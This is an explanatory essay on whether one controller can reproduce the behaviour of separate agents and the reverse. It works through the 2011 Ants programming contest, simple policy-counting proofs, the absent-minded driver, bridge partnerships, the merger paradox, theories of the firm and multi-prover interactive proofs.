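# Can one mind simulate many separate agents, and can separate agents simulate one mind?

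## The question and its terms

In the theory of decision-making, a single controller receives every observation and chooses every action. A general who hears every scout and directs every company is close to a single controller. Separate agents each choose their own actions from their own observations, as the insects in a foraging colony do. The two arrangements often do the same work, so we can ask whether one can always replace the other.

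A natural first answer is that one mind can always simulate a group, because it can work through each member's part, but a group cannot simulate one mind, because no member knows enough. This answer often comes with a corollary that if every member has all the information, the group has become one mind in several places. Whether these claims hold depends on what it means to "simulate" a mind or a group, what counts as having the same information, and how much time, memory and communication are available.

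### An argument about ants

Programmers stated that answer and argued against it in late 2011. The occasion was the AI Challenge, a contest started by the University of Waterloo's computer science club and sponsored by Google. The game that autumn was Ants, and each entrant submitted one program, a bot, to command a colony on a grid with water, food and rival colonies. Submissions closed on 18 December. *Automated Player for Game AI Challenge* (Fifik, 2012), a bachelor's thesis by one of the entrants, sets out the rules. An ant sees only the squares within a fixed radius, but the bot learns each turn what is on every square that any of its ants can see. It then gives each ant at most one order, which is to step north, south, east or west.

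In *AI Challenge Ants*, a LessWrong thread about a possible team entry, one commenter wondered why nobody had mentioned how real ant colonies organise themselves from the bottom up. No single ant can grasp the scale of a river, the commenter wrote, yet ants together bridge it with leaves and their own bodies. Another member, lavalamp, doubted that a bot should copy them, and compared dividing up the control to writing a chess engine with a different AI for each piece. A single mind that sees what the ants see could never do worse than them, lavalamp argued, because at worst it could run each ant's rules itself, whereas individual ants could not do the same for one large mind, partly because they would lack its information.

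Under pressure lavalamp shortened this to three assertions:

- A unified mind can always simulate separate agents.
- Separate agents cannot simulate a unified mind.
- Separate agents with simultaneous access to all the information the unified mind would have cease to be separate agents.

The short version leaves out the word "individually" and so claims more than the argument supports. One ant obviously cannot stand in for a large mind, but the claim that all the ants together cannot do so needs an argument.

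The other commenter accepted that a unified mind can simulate separate agents, but only "to within its available resources", and had already objected that a single mind can attend to only so many events at once. The commenter lavalamp considered this a limit of human minds, since no law forbids a mind from running several trains of thought. These points can both be true, because a controller might be able to follow a rule in principle even if a given machine can't work the rule out before it has to act.

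A more radical reply, which the commenter took from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, was that there is no unified mind to simulate. Minsky (1977), in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, drew on a theory he was developing with Seymour Papert, in which the mind is an organised society of communicating "agents", each very simple by itself. The theory got its name from his 1986 book, *The Society of Mind*. In the prologue, included in Simon & Schuster's extract, he promises to show how to build a mind from little parts, "each mindless by itself". Singh, in *Examining the Society of Mind*, puts each agent on the scale of a typical component of a computer program. No agent has an overview. Closer To Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind* quotes Minsky as saying that parts of the brain get some idea of what other parts are doing, but "there's no place that knows everything".

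If Minsky is right, a human brain is not a single controller in the sense above, and so the most familiar example of a unified mind is not one. This doesn't refute lavalamp's claims about unified minds, because a bot in Ants does receive everything its ants see. One participant in the thread made roughly this point, reading lavalamp as talking about the program and not about people. A single controller of that kind can still have parts. nhaehnle (2011), whose entry ranked in the top 20 for much of the contest, divided the bot into modules that each selected goals for the ants, which made its internal structure a little like one of Minsky's societies.

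Real ants also coordinate through the traces they leave in their surroundings, which biologists call stigmergy. *Stigmergy and Pickering's Mangle* gives the example of a wasp or termite building a nest. The insect probably has no idea of the finished pattern. It follows a fixed set of responses, and the half-built nest triggers the next step. The essay compares the insect and nest to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a simple device reads and writes marks on a tape. It concludes that the whole can be more intelligent than the insect. In *AI Challenge Ants* the commenter argued that such traces turn independent agents into "an operationally unified whole". The traces do let the group store information that no member has to remember. But another ant has to come across a trace before it can act on it, and how closely a group using traces can match a single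 controller is a separate formal problem.

Later in the thread the two sides moved closer. Someone arguing for the single controller suggested that separate agents with extremely fast communication would approach the performance of a unified mind, and that a mind with poor internal communication would approach the performance of separate agents, which makes the difference one of degree. The commenter still bet that communication inside a human mind is more than ten times better than communication among ants, and gave the speed of light as the basic limit for an electronic brain. This position weakens the unqualified claim that separate agents cannot simulate a unified mind. It also moves the discussion from which actions are possible to how well a system performs, which can differ between systems with the same possible actions.

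The last exchange was about the word "simultaneous". Ants is a turn-based game, so nothing in it changes while a bot thinks. One commenter held that this is all the simultaneity needed, because a bot thinks after seeing the result of one turn and before choosing its next move. The defender of ant colonies answered that the unity is then a by-product of turn-based games, and that we learn nothing about cognition from it. A third participant drew the opposite conclusion, that if nothing can act as a unified mind in real time, that is significant in itself. Both conclusions assume that all the agents must receive the same information at the same instant. A real-time system could meet the weaker condition that all the information arrives before the decision is due. That would still leave open what each agent knows about the others' knowledge.

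### Local rules in a central program

The contest tested lavalamp's advice. The winner, xathis, had a single controller's view of the game but made little use of it. In the comments on D_Alex's post-mortem, *AI Challenge* (2012), the LessWrong member gwern quoted the winner as saying that the bot ignored how many ants it had, how large its territory was, and whether it was winning. Apart from moves away from its hills, every move depended "entirely on the local environment of the ant".

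But the bot did coordinate its ants, above all in combat, as JonathanLivengood pointed out in the same comments. According to Fifik, it sorted the ants into groups and searched through each group's possible moves together against the enemy's possible replies. Other entrants relied more on an overview of the colony. runevision (2011) assigned 12 per cent of the ants to defence and a third to attacks on enemy hills, shares that no ant could work out without knowing the size of the colony. In response to D_Alex's post-mortem, lavalamp, who finished 326th, admitted having spent too long trying to get the right behaviour to emerge by itself, when it would have been better to program it directly.

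So a player could win Ants while ignoring most of what a single controller knows. This is evidence about how much the extra knowledge was worth in that game, but it doesn't settle lavalamp's claim that separate ants could not have matched every possible bot.

Such cases also don't settle what should count as a separate agent. In the post-mortem comments, printing-spoon insisted that the ants were only dots that the programmer moves around. JonathanLivengood replied with the example of a program that rolls a four-sided die for each ant on each turn to decide whether it steps north, south, east or west. The program imposes no global constraint, so one may as well describe each ant as having its own very simple decision rule. Both descriptions fit the program. Resolving the disagreement requires asking which observations each action can depend on.

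### Policies, with two ants

Suppose two ants, Left and Right, act for a single turn. Each sees one square, which either holds food or is empty, and each can step forward or wait. They cannot communicate.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible history of observations. With only one turn, a history is one observation, so Left's policy has two entries, one for seeing food and one for seeing an empty square. Each entry has two options, so Left has four possible policies, one of which is "step forward only if there is food". Right also has four. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 joint policies here.

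A single controller commanding the same two ants sees both squares, so it can observe four things: food on both squares, only the left, only the right, or neither. For each observation it picks one of four pairs of actions, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible policies.

A second turn, with new squares to look at, makes the difference between the two counts much larger. Each ant's policy now has six entries, two for the first turn and four for the second, which gives 2⁶ = 64 policies per ant and 64² = 4,096 joint policies. The controller's policy has 4 + 16 = 20 entries with four options each, which gives 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, policies.

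These counts make lavalamp's position plausible but do not prove it in general. Real agents may talk, leave traces or use random numbers they all received beforehand, and each of these lets them do more together.

An entry in a policy can be a set of probabilities instead of a fixed action. In *Dinner with Ambiants*, the task of a 2004 programming contest, contestants had to program ants of this kind. Each ant runs a short list of numbered states, and at one point in the sample program a random draw determines whether the ant turns right or moves forward.

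Contests like that one come much closer than Ants to real separate agents. In *brain.ant*, cristoper describes another, in which 200 ants run the same program but each senses only nearby cells, and they can coordinate only through pheromone trails. Each ant is a separate controller because it applies the program to its own observations, so two ants in different places may act differently, and neither knows why the other acted as it did. Since all 200 collect food for the same score, they are also a team, meaning separate agents who share one aim but not all their observations.

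### Four senses of "simulate"

In the plain sense, to simulate something is to produce the same actions with the same probabilities in every situation. A group might win as often as a single controller while making quite different moves, and it would then have matched the controller's results without simulating it. Anything that does simulate the controller also gets the same results, provided the rest of the world responds in the same way. Proof is the natural kind of evidence for simulation, because no one can test every situation. An experiment can reveal a mismatch, but it can't rule one out in situations that haven't been tried.

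Producing the same actions in time is harder. A bot in Ants that overran its time limit lost all its orders for that turn and took no further part in the game. *AI Challenge 2011 Results*, a report by the entrant who came 71st of 7,897, gives the limit as 500 milliseconds, while Fifik's thesis implies about a second. Fifik ran into the limit with a method that treats the ants as cooperating agents. Each ant in turn adjusts its move to improve the colony's coverage of the map, and the rounds continue until no adjustment helps. The ants behaved well, but even with three seconds per turn the program could handle only 20 of them. A single controller had to do the computation for every ant, whereas 20 real ants would each have had their own brain. One student's program doesn't establish the minimum time the method needs. Firmer evidence comes from mathematical results on how much computation and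 communication tasks require, and from machines that engineers have built to act as one. Experiments with language models, AI systems that produce text from the text they receive, are also relevant because they can compare one model that has all the information with several that each have part of it.

Others may also react to who is acting, as well as to the actions. In Ants they could not, because a rival bot received the locations and owners of the visible ants but no information about whether one program or fifty controlled a colony. People who bargain with a committee often know that it is a committee, and may try to divide it. If they do, a single controller that copies every member's policy could still get a different outcome than the committee would. Game theory, the mathematical study of decision-makers who respond to one another, is the main source of evidence on this sense of the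 word.

Having the same experience is the hardest of the four to establish. The defender of ant colonies in *AI Challenge Ants* saw nothing that would in principle stop a colony from being sentient, and Closer To Truth raises the question of where the sense of a unified self comes from if no part of the brain knows everything. Counting policies cannot settle such questions, because two systems could match in every action, to the millisecond, and we still might not know whether each contained one subject, several or none. The closest evidence comes from case reports on people and animals whose brains are divided or joined in unusual ways, but even there an observer has only behaviour, anatomy and, from people, testimony to go on.

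## Proof that one controller can copy a group's behaviour

The commenter lavalamp argued that a single mind could at worst run each ant's rules itself. This is most of a proof, and the earlier example of the ants Left and Right completes it. Each ant sees one square and either steps forward or waits. Suppose both follow the policy "step forward only if there is food". The controller uses only Left's square to work out what Left would do under this policy, and gives Left that order. It then does the same for Right, using only Right's square. Its orders therefore match what the ants would have done by themselves.

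The table shows this copy written out for the controller, with one row for each thing the controller can observe. The last column gives a different policy, under which each ant steps forward only if there is food on the other ant's square.

| Left's square | Right's square | Copy of the two ants | A policy the ants cannot follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | food | both step | both step |
| food | empty | Left steps, Right waits | Left waits, Right steps |
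| empty | food | Left waits, Right steps | Left steps, Right waits |
| empty | empty | both wait | both wait |

The same method turns each of the ants' 16 joint policies into a different one of the controller's 256. A controller policy is one of these 16 exactly when it gives Left the same order in all rows where Left's square looks the same, and likewise for Right. The policy in the last column is not one of them, because Left steps in the first row and waits in the second, although Left's square holds food in both.

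If the policies contain probabilities, the controller must also copy how the ants' choices go together. Suppose each ant tosses its own coin to decide whether to step. The four combinations of moves then have a probability of 1/4 each. A controller that tossed one coin for both ants would make each of them step half the time, as it should, but they would always step together. It therefore draws a separate random number for each ant, and the probability of any pair of orders is a product:

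P(a, b | x, y) = L(a | x) × R(b | y)

Here L(a | x) is the probability that Left takes action a after observing x, and R(b | y) is the probability that Right takes action b after observing y. If the ants had all received the same random numbers in advance (shared randomness), the controller would draw those numbers once and use them in both policies.

In a task with several turns, the same argument applies to each turn. On the first turn, the controller produces every pair of actions with the right probability. If the world reacts only to the actions, the next observations also have the right probabilities, and the controller applies each ant's policy to that ant's own history. The argument still holds if the ants communicate, since sending a message is an action and receiving one is an observation. If Left would have told Right about its square, the controller works out the message and uses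 it as an input to Right's policy. It can treat a scent mark on the ground in the same way.

If the controller and the ants pursue the same goal, the controller's best result is at least as good as the ants', because it can use any of their 16 joint policies. The two results can be equal. For example, if the colony gains a point for each ant that steps onto food and loses a point for each that steps onto an empty square, no controller can improve on the rule "step forward only if there is food". When the members of a group have different goals, a controller can still copy them, but there is no single score for comparing the results.

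### The same proof in terms of information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a version of this proof for questions that have a correct answer. They compare one language model that has the full context, meaning all the text available for the task, with a group that answers on the basis of messages its members pass along. Call the correct answer Y, the full context C and the messages M. The group produces M from C, perhaps with some randomness, so M cannot contain anything about Y that was not already in C. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, puts this as

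I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

One signal can carry more information than another and still lead to more wrong guesses, so this doesn't yet show whether the single model or the group makes fewer mistakes. Tran and Kiela settle that by having the single model copy the group. It draws a message from C with the same probabilities as the group, then applies the group's own rule for turning a message into an answer. Suppose that for some question the group writes a good message with probability 0.7 and a poor one with probability 0.3, and that it answers correctly nine times in ten after the good message and four times in ten after the poor one. The group is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The copy goes through the same two steps with the same probabilities, so it is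 right equally often. The lowest error rate achievable from C therefore can't be higher than the lowest achievable from M.

In that proof, no member of the group learns anything outside C. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) allows for members who do, for instance by looking something up in a database. Proposition 6 in the version dated 31 March 2026 compares a network of such members with a central decision-maker that receives every signal, shared or private, and makes the best possible use of them all. The network's messages run forward to a final decision, without loops. The network's expected loss is never smaller than the central decision-maker's, because its final decision depends only on those signals and on random numbers that carry no further information about the correct answer.

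This theorem covers less than the proof with the ants in one respect, because it applies only when no member's actions can change what another member observes. But it does clarify that a fair comparison gives the single model all the observations the group receives. A group whose members look things up can beat a single model that has only the shared text without contradicting the theorem.

### What the controller needs

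These proofs show that a suitable policy exists. To carry it out, the controller needs to know the agents' policies and every observation those policies depend on. A controller that knows only that the ants are foraging can't simulate them, although it might find a policy of its own that collects as much food. The proofs also ignore computing limits, which restricted Fifik's program to 20 ants.

The controller also has to retain and use everything it receives, which Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization". They represent a single model's failure to do this as a process that deletes, masks or distorts part of its context, C. The messages M still can't carry more information than C, but they may carry more than the single model manages to use. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, point out that the dominance results hold for an agent whose accuracy at each step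 does not depend on how much text it has accumulated. In their example of a model reconciling a ledger, which uses numbers they chose for plausibility, the failure rate per transaction rises from about 1 per cent at the start to 19 per cent at the hundredth. A group can avoid much of this rise by switching to a fresh agent every few steps, but it loses whatever the handover notes leave out.

### A driver who forgets

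Forgetting can make the first claim fail completely, as an example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) shows. A driver has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the two exits apart, and when he reaches one he doesn't remember whether he has already passed the other, so any fixed plan must have him do the same thing at both. He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always continues.

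He can do better by chance. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

If the driver tosses a fair coin at each intersection (p = 1/2), his expected payoff is 1.25. His best strategy is to continue with probability p = 2/3, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. If he could remember whether he had already passed an intersection, he would continue at the first, exit at the second, and get 4.

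Suppose two separate agents control the car, one at each intersection, and each knows which intersection is its own. Without communicating, they can get the car home every time if the first continues and the second exits. The forgetful driver can't copy them, even though he makes every decision himself. This is consistent with the proof, because each agent knows where it is and the driver doesn't when he decides. But lavalamp's claim that a unified mind can "always" simulate separate agents holds only for a mind that remembers enough.

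Randomising helps the driver because he may face the same decision twice without knowing it, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. Following the mathematician John Isbell, they prove that a lone decision-maker who isn't absentminded can always do as well with a fixed plan as by randomising, even if he forgets other things. A controller that remembers everything therefore doesn't need random numbers to get the best result, but it does need them to simulate a group that randomises.

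The driver planned to exit with probability 1/3, so he reaches the second intersection only two-thirds as often as the first. When he arrives at an intersection, he can reasonably put the probability that it is the first at 3/5. If he then recalculates the best rule for the rest of the trip, he finds he should exit with probability 2/3, although his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein consider this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations, but that no inconsistency follows.

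Piccione and Rubinstein examine one resolution that divides the driver into two agents. Each assumes that his "twin-self" at the other intersection will exit with probability 1/3. Exiting and continuing then have the same expected payoff, 8/5, so neither agent has reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find this reasoning appealing but not always valid. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extend it to games with several players, where it restores standard equilibrium properties that forgetting would otherwise destroy.

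### Bridge partners as one player

Isbell suggested in 1957 that a forgetful decision-maker could be an organisation whose agents have the same interests but act at different moments and can't tell each other everything. Partners in bridge are in this position. North and South win or lose together, but North bids without seeing South's cards.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book established game theory as a field, treated bridge as a game between two players. The player "North–South" looks at North's cards when it is North's turn to bid and has forgotten them when it looks at South's. It remembers only what is public, such as the earlier bids. It makes each decision with exactly the information available to the partner whose turn it is, so the forgetful player and the partnership have the same options.

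Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, model the bidding in this way. Each of the four seats receives a secret hand and then passes or makes a bid higher than the last one. They note that forgetting makes such games much harder to solve in general. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) gives an algorithm that converts any two-player zero-sum game with forgetting into an equivalent game without it. The conversion cannot simply show the player both partners' hands, because the player could then do things the partners could not.

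So "one player" in game theory does not have to be a single controller. In bridge, a single controller would see all 26 of its side's cards when making each bid. The forgetful player never sees them all at once, and is just another way to describe two separate agents.

In 1953, Harold Kuhn did the reverse and divided one player into several agents, one for each information set. An information set is a set of situations that the player cannot tell apart when choosing. De Lara (2024) similarly represents an individual who acts twice as two agents. Kuhn's theorem shows that one player and several agents can randomise in the same ways if the player has perfect recall, meaning that the player remembers everything they observed and did.

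Suppose a player must name heads or tails twice, and wants the two answers to match without anyone being able to predict them. A player who remembers the first answer can choose it at random and repeat it. Two agents who can't communicate and each toss a coin match only half the time. To match every time and stay unpredictable, they need shared randomness, such as one coin toss before they separate. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem* (2020) proves that a player with perfect recall loses nothing if each of the player's agents picks its plan at random, independently of the others. Without perfect recall this can fail, and bridge partners may gain from choosing a joint plan at random in advance.

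In work published in 1975, Reinhard Selten also had a player's agents choose separately, each with the player's own payoffs, and allowed for a small chance of error at every decision. Agents who choose this way can settle on a worse plan than the best one available to them. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a player chooses L or R, forgets the choice, and then chooses l or r. The best plan is R followed by r, and a controller that chooses both moves together would pick it. But if the first agent expects l, its best choice is L, and if the second expects L, its best choice is l, so they can settle on L and l. With perfect recall, the player's best plans and the plans its agents can settle on lead to the same results, provided the agents' beliefs fit the plan and each choice is best given those beliefs.

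*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) measures the value of memory as the ratio of a player's payoff with perfect recall to their payoff without it. For the driver this is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. The paper also gives a game in which perfect recall for one player leaves both players worse off. This could not happen to a player acting alone, who could ignore the additional memories, but a second player can expect those memories to affect what the first player does and act differently as a result.

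## When outsiders respond to a group differently than to one controller

A controller that can copy a group's every move may still fail to get the group's results if outsiders react to who they think is choosing the moves. Economists found a simple case of this while studying mergers.

### Two firms that earn less as one

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each chooses its output without seeing the others' choices, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Augustin Cournot, who analysed it in 1838.

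A firm that expects the others to produce R in total earns q(1 − R − q) if it produces q. This is highest at q = (1 − R)/2. When all three firms choose this way and correctly expect the others to, each produces 1/4. The price is then also 1/4, so each firm earns 1/16, and A and B together earn 1/8.

Now A and B merge, and one manager sets the output of both plants. Only two sellers remain, and by the same formula each produces 1/3. The price is 1/3 and each seller earns 1/9. The merged firm earns less than the 1/8 that A and B earned in total before the merger, while C's profit rises from 1/16 to 1/9.

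Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, showed that mergers can reduce the joint profits of the firms that merge, which economists now call the merger paradox. It seems paradoxical because the merged firm could still produce 1/4 at each plant. Their 1980 working paper, *Losses from Merger*, explained why it would not. If C went on producing 1/4, the merged firm would earn more by cutting its total output from 1/2 to 3/8, because a cut at one plant raises the price the other plant receives. C expects the cut and produces more. In this example, C's expansion costs the merged firm more than it gains by coordinating its plants.

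| Arrangement | Output of A and B | Output of C | Price | Profit of A and B | Profit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 (0.125) | 1/16 |
| A and B merge, and C doesn't know | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 9/64 (0.141) | 3/32 |
| A and B merge, and C knows | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/9 |
| The merged firm fixes its output first, and C sees it | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 (0.125) | 1/16 |

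The merged firm would gain if C had not heard of the merger, so the loss comes from C's knowledge of it. The firm can also avoid the loss by fixing its output first and showing C that it has. In this example, its best output is then exactly what A and B produced in total as separate firms. Salant and colleagues point out that a merged firm that moves first never loses by merging. When both sides choose at once, the merged firm cannot convince C that it will produce as much as A and B did.

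In this model a merger loses money unless at least 80 per cent of the firms take part. With five firms, four have to merge to break even, since their combined profit is 4/36 before the merger and the same amount, 1/9, after it. A merger of all the firms is always profitable, because it leaves no outsiders to respond.

The model is a doubtful guide to real mergers. Its authors acknowledge that most economists find its assumption about how firms treat their rivals unrealistic, and that a merger may also save costs. Creane and Davidson write in *Multidivisional Firms, Internal Competition and the Merger Paradox* that merging always benefits the firms that merge in models where firms set prices instead of quantities. They also cite three empirical studies that seem to show outsiders losing from mergers, whereas in the Cournot model outsiders gain. But the model only has to be consistent to refute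 the claim that a single controller can never do worse than the separate agents it replaces.

### Divisions that decide alone

The merged firm could try to become two decision-makers again. Baye, Crocker and Ju (1996), in *Divisionalization, Franchising, and Divestiture Incentives in Oligopoly*, model firms that divide their production among autonomous units, which compete with one another and with outsiders. Suppose the merged firm makes plants A and B separate divisions and pays each manager that division's profit. Each manager and C then choose an output of 1/4, and the firm earns 1/8, the same as A and B together earned before the merger.

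This works only if the head office leaves the managers alone. But once C has settled on 1/4, the firm would earn more if the head office cut total output to 3/8. If C expects the head office to override the managers, C will produce 1/3, just as if the divisions did not exist.

A firm that has never merged can also profit from dividing. When two undivided firms compete, each earns 1/9. If one splits into two independent divisions, three units share the market and the divided firm earns 2/16, or 1/8. Its rival has the same incentive, but if both firms split in two, each earns only 2/25, or 0.08. Baye and colleagues find that firms set up competing units even though these are costly to form. The added competition lowers profits but benefits society as a whole.

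Creane and Davidson describe how a firm can profit from divisions that are only partly separate. The parent company has some divisions commit to an output first, and shows it to the others before they choose. Suppose four firms each earn 1/25, and two of them merge on these terms. The leading division knows that the more it produces, the less the other will produce, so it produces 1/3 and the other produces 1/6. The two outsiders, who see neither output before they choose, each produce 1/6. The merged firm earns 1/12, or about 0.083. The two earned 0.080 together as separate firms, and would earn 0.0625 under one manager.

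The leading division can count on the other to produce less because the two belong to one company and share their production plans. But the scheme also requires that each manager care only about one division's profit, and that outsiders know this. In this market, then, divisions that share plans but pursue separate profits earn more than either a single controller or two fully separate agents would. When firms compete on price, Creane and Davidson find that the parent does better by setting every division's price itself.

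Some companies let their own brands compete. Creane and Davidson describe two Marriott hotels of different brands in Ann Arbor that shared a parking lot, and they cite a study that found strong competition between brands within a hotel corporation. Such cases fit the theory but don't confirm it, since a company might run several brands simply because customers want different things.

### Why an owner's promise is hard to believe

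The temptation to interfere is central to an older puzzle about companies. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Oliver Williamson (1985) asked why a large firm cannot do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. His reasoning is close to lavalamp's argument about ants. A large firm could let each of its parts run as it did when it was independent and step in only where coordination brought a net gain, which Williamson calls selective intervention. Such a firm would never do worse than its parts and would sometimes do better, so merging would always pay, and eventually one firm would produce everything.

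Williamson once thought that information loss explained why this doesn't happen. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had found that messages change drastically as people pass them on. In one example, eighteen people redrew an owl, each working from the previous person's drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Reports and orders in a large firm also pass through many levels. But Williamson later rejected this explanation because a firm that intervenes selectively can leave most decisions where they were, so it doesn't need to send everything to the top.

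His later answer concerns promises. Suppose a manufacturer buys its supplier and keeps the former owner on as manager. To preserve the manager's incentive to cut costs, the manufacturer promises that the manager will keep the division's profit. The manager promises to take good care of the machines, but no longer owns them and can raise this year's profit by running them hard and putting off maintenance. The manufacturer controls the accounts, so it can shrink the division's profit by paying less for its parts or charging it more for depreciation. It also has to promise to intervene only when doing so brings a net gain, and to report and share that gain honestly.

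In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson concludes that none of these promises is self-enforcing. They might hold if the buyer, the supplier and an arbiter who cost nothing had common knowledge of the facts, meaning that each knew them, knew that the others knew them, and so on. In practice, neglect of a machine is discovered late and is hard to prove. A firm can reduce the abuses by paying the manager a salary instead of the division's profit, but the manager then has less reason to cut costs.

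Customers may respond to the change of owner too. Williamson notes that the manufacturer's rivals may be reluctant to order from a supplier the manufacturer has bought. The supplier could then lose business even if it offers the same parts on the same terms.

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives a more formal account, starting with a method for copying an independent firm. The buyer makes the former owner the manager of a subsidiary, keeps the price the two firms used to charge each other, and pays the manager the subsidiary's whole profit. If this worked, buying a firm could never do harm.

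Grossman and Hart's explanation of why it fails starts from the fact that no contract can cover every decision that may arise. They define ownership of an asset as the right to make the decisions about it that the contract leaves open. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book, and the contract doesn't mention a further print run. If another run turns out to be profitable, whoever owns the press decides whether it takes place.

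Ownership affects what people do beforehand. Suppose a second run would be worth 100 if the printer first spent 40 on preparations, and nothing otherwise. If she owns the press, the publisher has to bargain with her. An equal split gives her 50, which is more than she spent, so preparing is worthwhile. If the publisher owns the press, he can order the run and keep the whole 100. She expects this and doesn't prepare, so both end up with nothing.

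The publisher would like to promise not to use his power in this way. He can't put the promise in an enforceable contract, because ownership gives him power over the decisions that nobody could specify in advance. His ownership may also do some good by giving him more reason to make his own investments. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm buys another when gaining control raises the productivity of the buyer's management by more than losing control lowers the productivity of the seller's.

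Williamson objects that they ignore the misuse of machines and accounts, which he considers central, and that they assume a merger doesn't change what anyone can audit. The two sides disagree about where the costs come from, but in both theories an owner's power to interfere changes how a manager behaves, even if the owner never uses it.

This doesn't contradict the proof that one controller can copy a group. A firm's owner is not a single controller, because the managers still choose how hard to work and how carefully to treat the machines. A bot in Ants is a single controller, since its ants do whatever it orders and it doesn't have to promise them anything.

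### Two suspects in separate rooms

Separation can also help an outsider check whether people are telling the truth. Suppose two suspects claim they had dinner together on the night of a burglary. A detective questions them in separate rooms and asks who arrived first, what each of them ate and who paid. If the dinner took place, both can answer from memory. Otherwise, they have to foresee the questions and agree on answers beforehand. If they were questioned together, each could adjust his answers to fit the other's.

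Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. A verifier with limited computing time questions two provers, who have unlimited computing power and want to convince the verifier of a claim, whether or not it is true. The provers may plan together beforehand but cannot communicate once questioning begins. The researchers designed the model for cryptography. They wanted proofs that reveal nothing except that the claim is true, and that don't rely on the usual unproved assumption that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse.

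A map puzzle shows how the separation helps. Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so any colouring with only three colours gives two neighbours the same colour. Suppose two provers claim to have a three-colour map of these countries on which no neighbours match. For each prover, the verifier independently picks one of the four countries at random and asks what colour it is. The provers' answers must match if they were asked about the same country and differ otherwise.

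A single prover who hears both questions can always pass this test by giving the same colour twice if the countries are the same and two different colours if they differ. Separated provers can't, because each hears only one question, just as the ants Left and Right each respond to one observation. Each prover therefore needs a rule that assigns a colour to every country. The best they can do is agree on a map in which only two countries share a colour. The verifier catches them when it asks one prover about one of these countries and the other prover about the other, which happens in 2 of the 16 pairs of questions. Their chance of passing 20 rounds with fresh questions is about 7 per cent. Shared randomness doesn't improve this chance, because random numbers only let them choose among such rules.

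A verifier could check this small map without help. Two provers become valuable when a claim is far beyond what the verifier could check alone, and computer scientists have worked out which claims those are. With one prover, the verifier can check exactly the claims in a class called PSPACE. A computer can settle these with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the length of the claim, although it may take an enormous amount of time. With two or more separated provers, the verifier can check exactly the claims in NEXP, whose proofs may be exponentially long. The standard notation for these two theorems is

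IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP

where IP stands for interactive proofs with one prover and MIP for those with several. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008), a survey that also uses the comparison with suspects, attributes the power of MIP to the provers' inability to communicate. Two provers are enough, even if the verifier sends each of them only one message.

Everything in PSPACE is also in NEXP. Computer scientists generally believe that NEXP is larger, but no one has proved it, so the advantage of two provers over one is also unproved. *Entanglement in Interactive Proof Systems with Binary Answers* reports a related argument by Kitaev and Watrous about a single prover who exchanges quantum messages with the verifier. If such a prover could simulate several ordinary ones, EXP would equal NEXP, and computer scientists believe those classes are different too.

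A single prover could give every answer that two honest provers would give, but it could also give answers that two separated provers could not have coordinated. The same answers are therefore weaker evidence when they come from one prover.

### How outsiders can know

Even if the provers can't send messages, their answers may not be independent enough. They might share entangled particles, whose measurements can be correlated in ways that shared randomness cannot reproduce. *Quantum Computational Complexity* notes that entangled provers can cheat on some two-prover tests that ordinary provers can't. *Entanglement in Interactive Proof Systems with Binary Answers* examines tests in which each prover answers with a single bit and the verifier looks only at whether the two bits agree. Entanglement reduces what a verifier can check with these tests, provided that EXP and NEXP differ. If the provers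 had hypothetical devices that let them coordinate their answers perfectly, the verifier could check only the claims in PSPACE, no more than with one prover.

But honest provers can use entanglement too, and a verifier can design its questions to take advantage of this. *MIP\*=RE* (2020) proves that a verifier questioning two entangled provers can check any claim that a computer search would eventually confirm, however long the search might take, such as the claim that a given program will stop running. The result still depends on the provers being unable to communicate.

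If the suspects only seem to be separated and have a hidden telephone, the detective may take their matching answers as evidence of a dinner that never happened. Conversely, a firm can be harmed when its divisions really are independent but its rival doesn't know it. Suppose C believes that one manager runs divisions A and B, and therefore produces 1/3. If the division managers know this, each does best to produce 2/9, and together they earn 8/81, or about 0.099, which is less than the 1/9 they would earn under one manager.

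C can't tell from output alone whether the divisions are independent, because a single manager could have ordered the same amounts. The detective has the same problem, because one person who heard both sets of questions could give any pair of answers that two isolated suspects could. Outsiders who need to know whether they face one decision-maker or several must therefore look for evidence beyond the actions, such as who owns the plants, how the managers are paid, or whether the rooms are soundproof.

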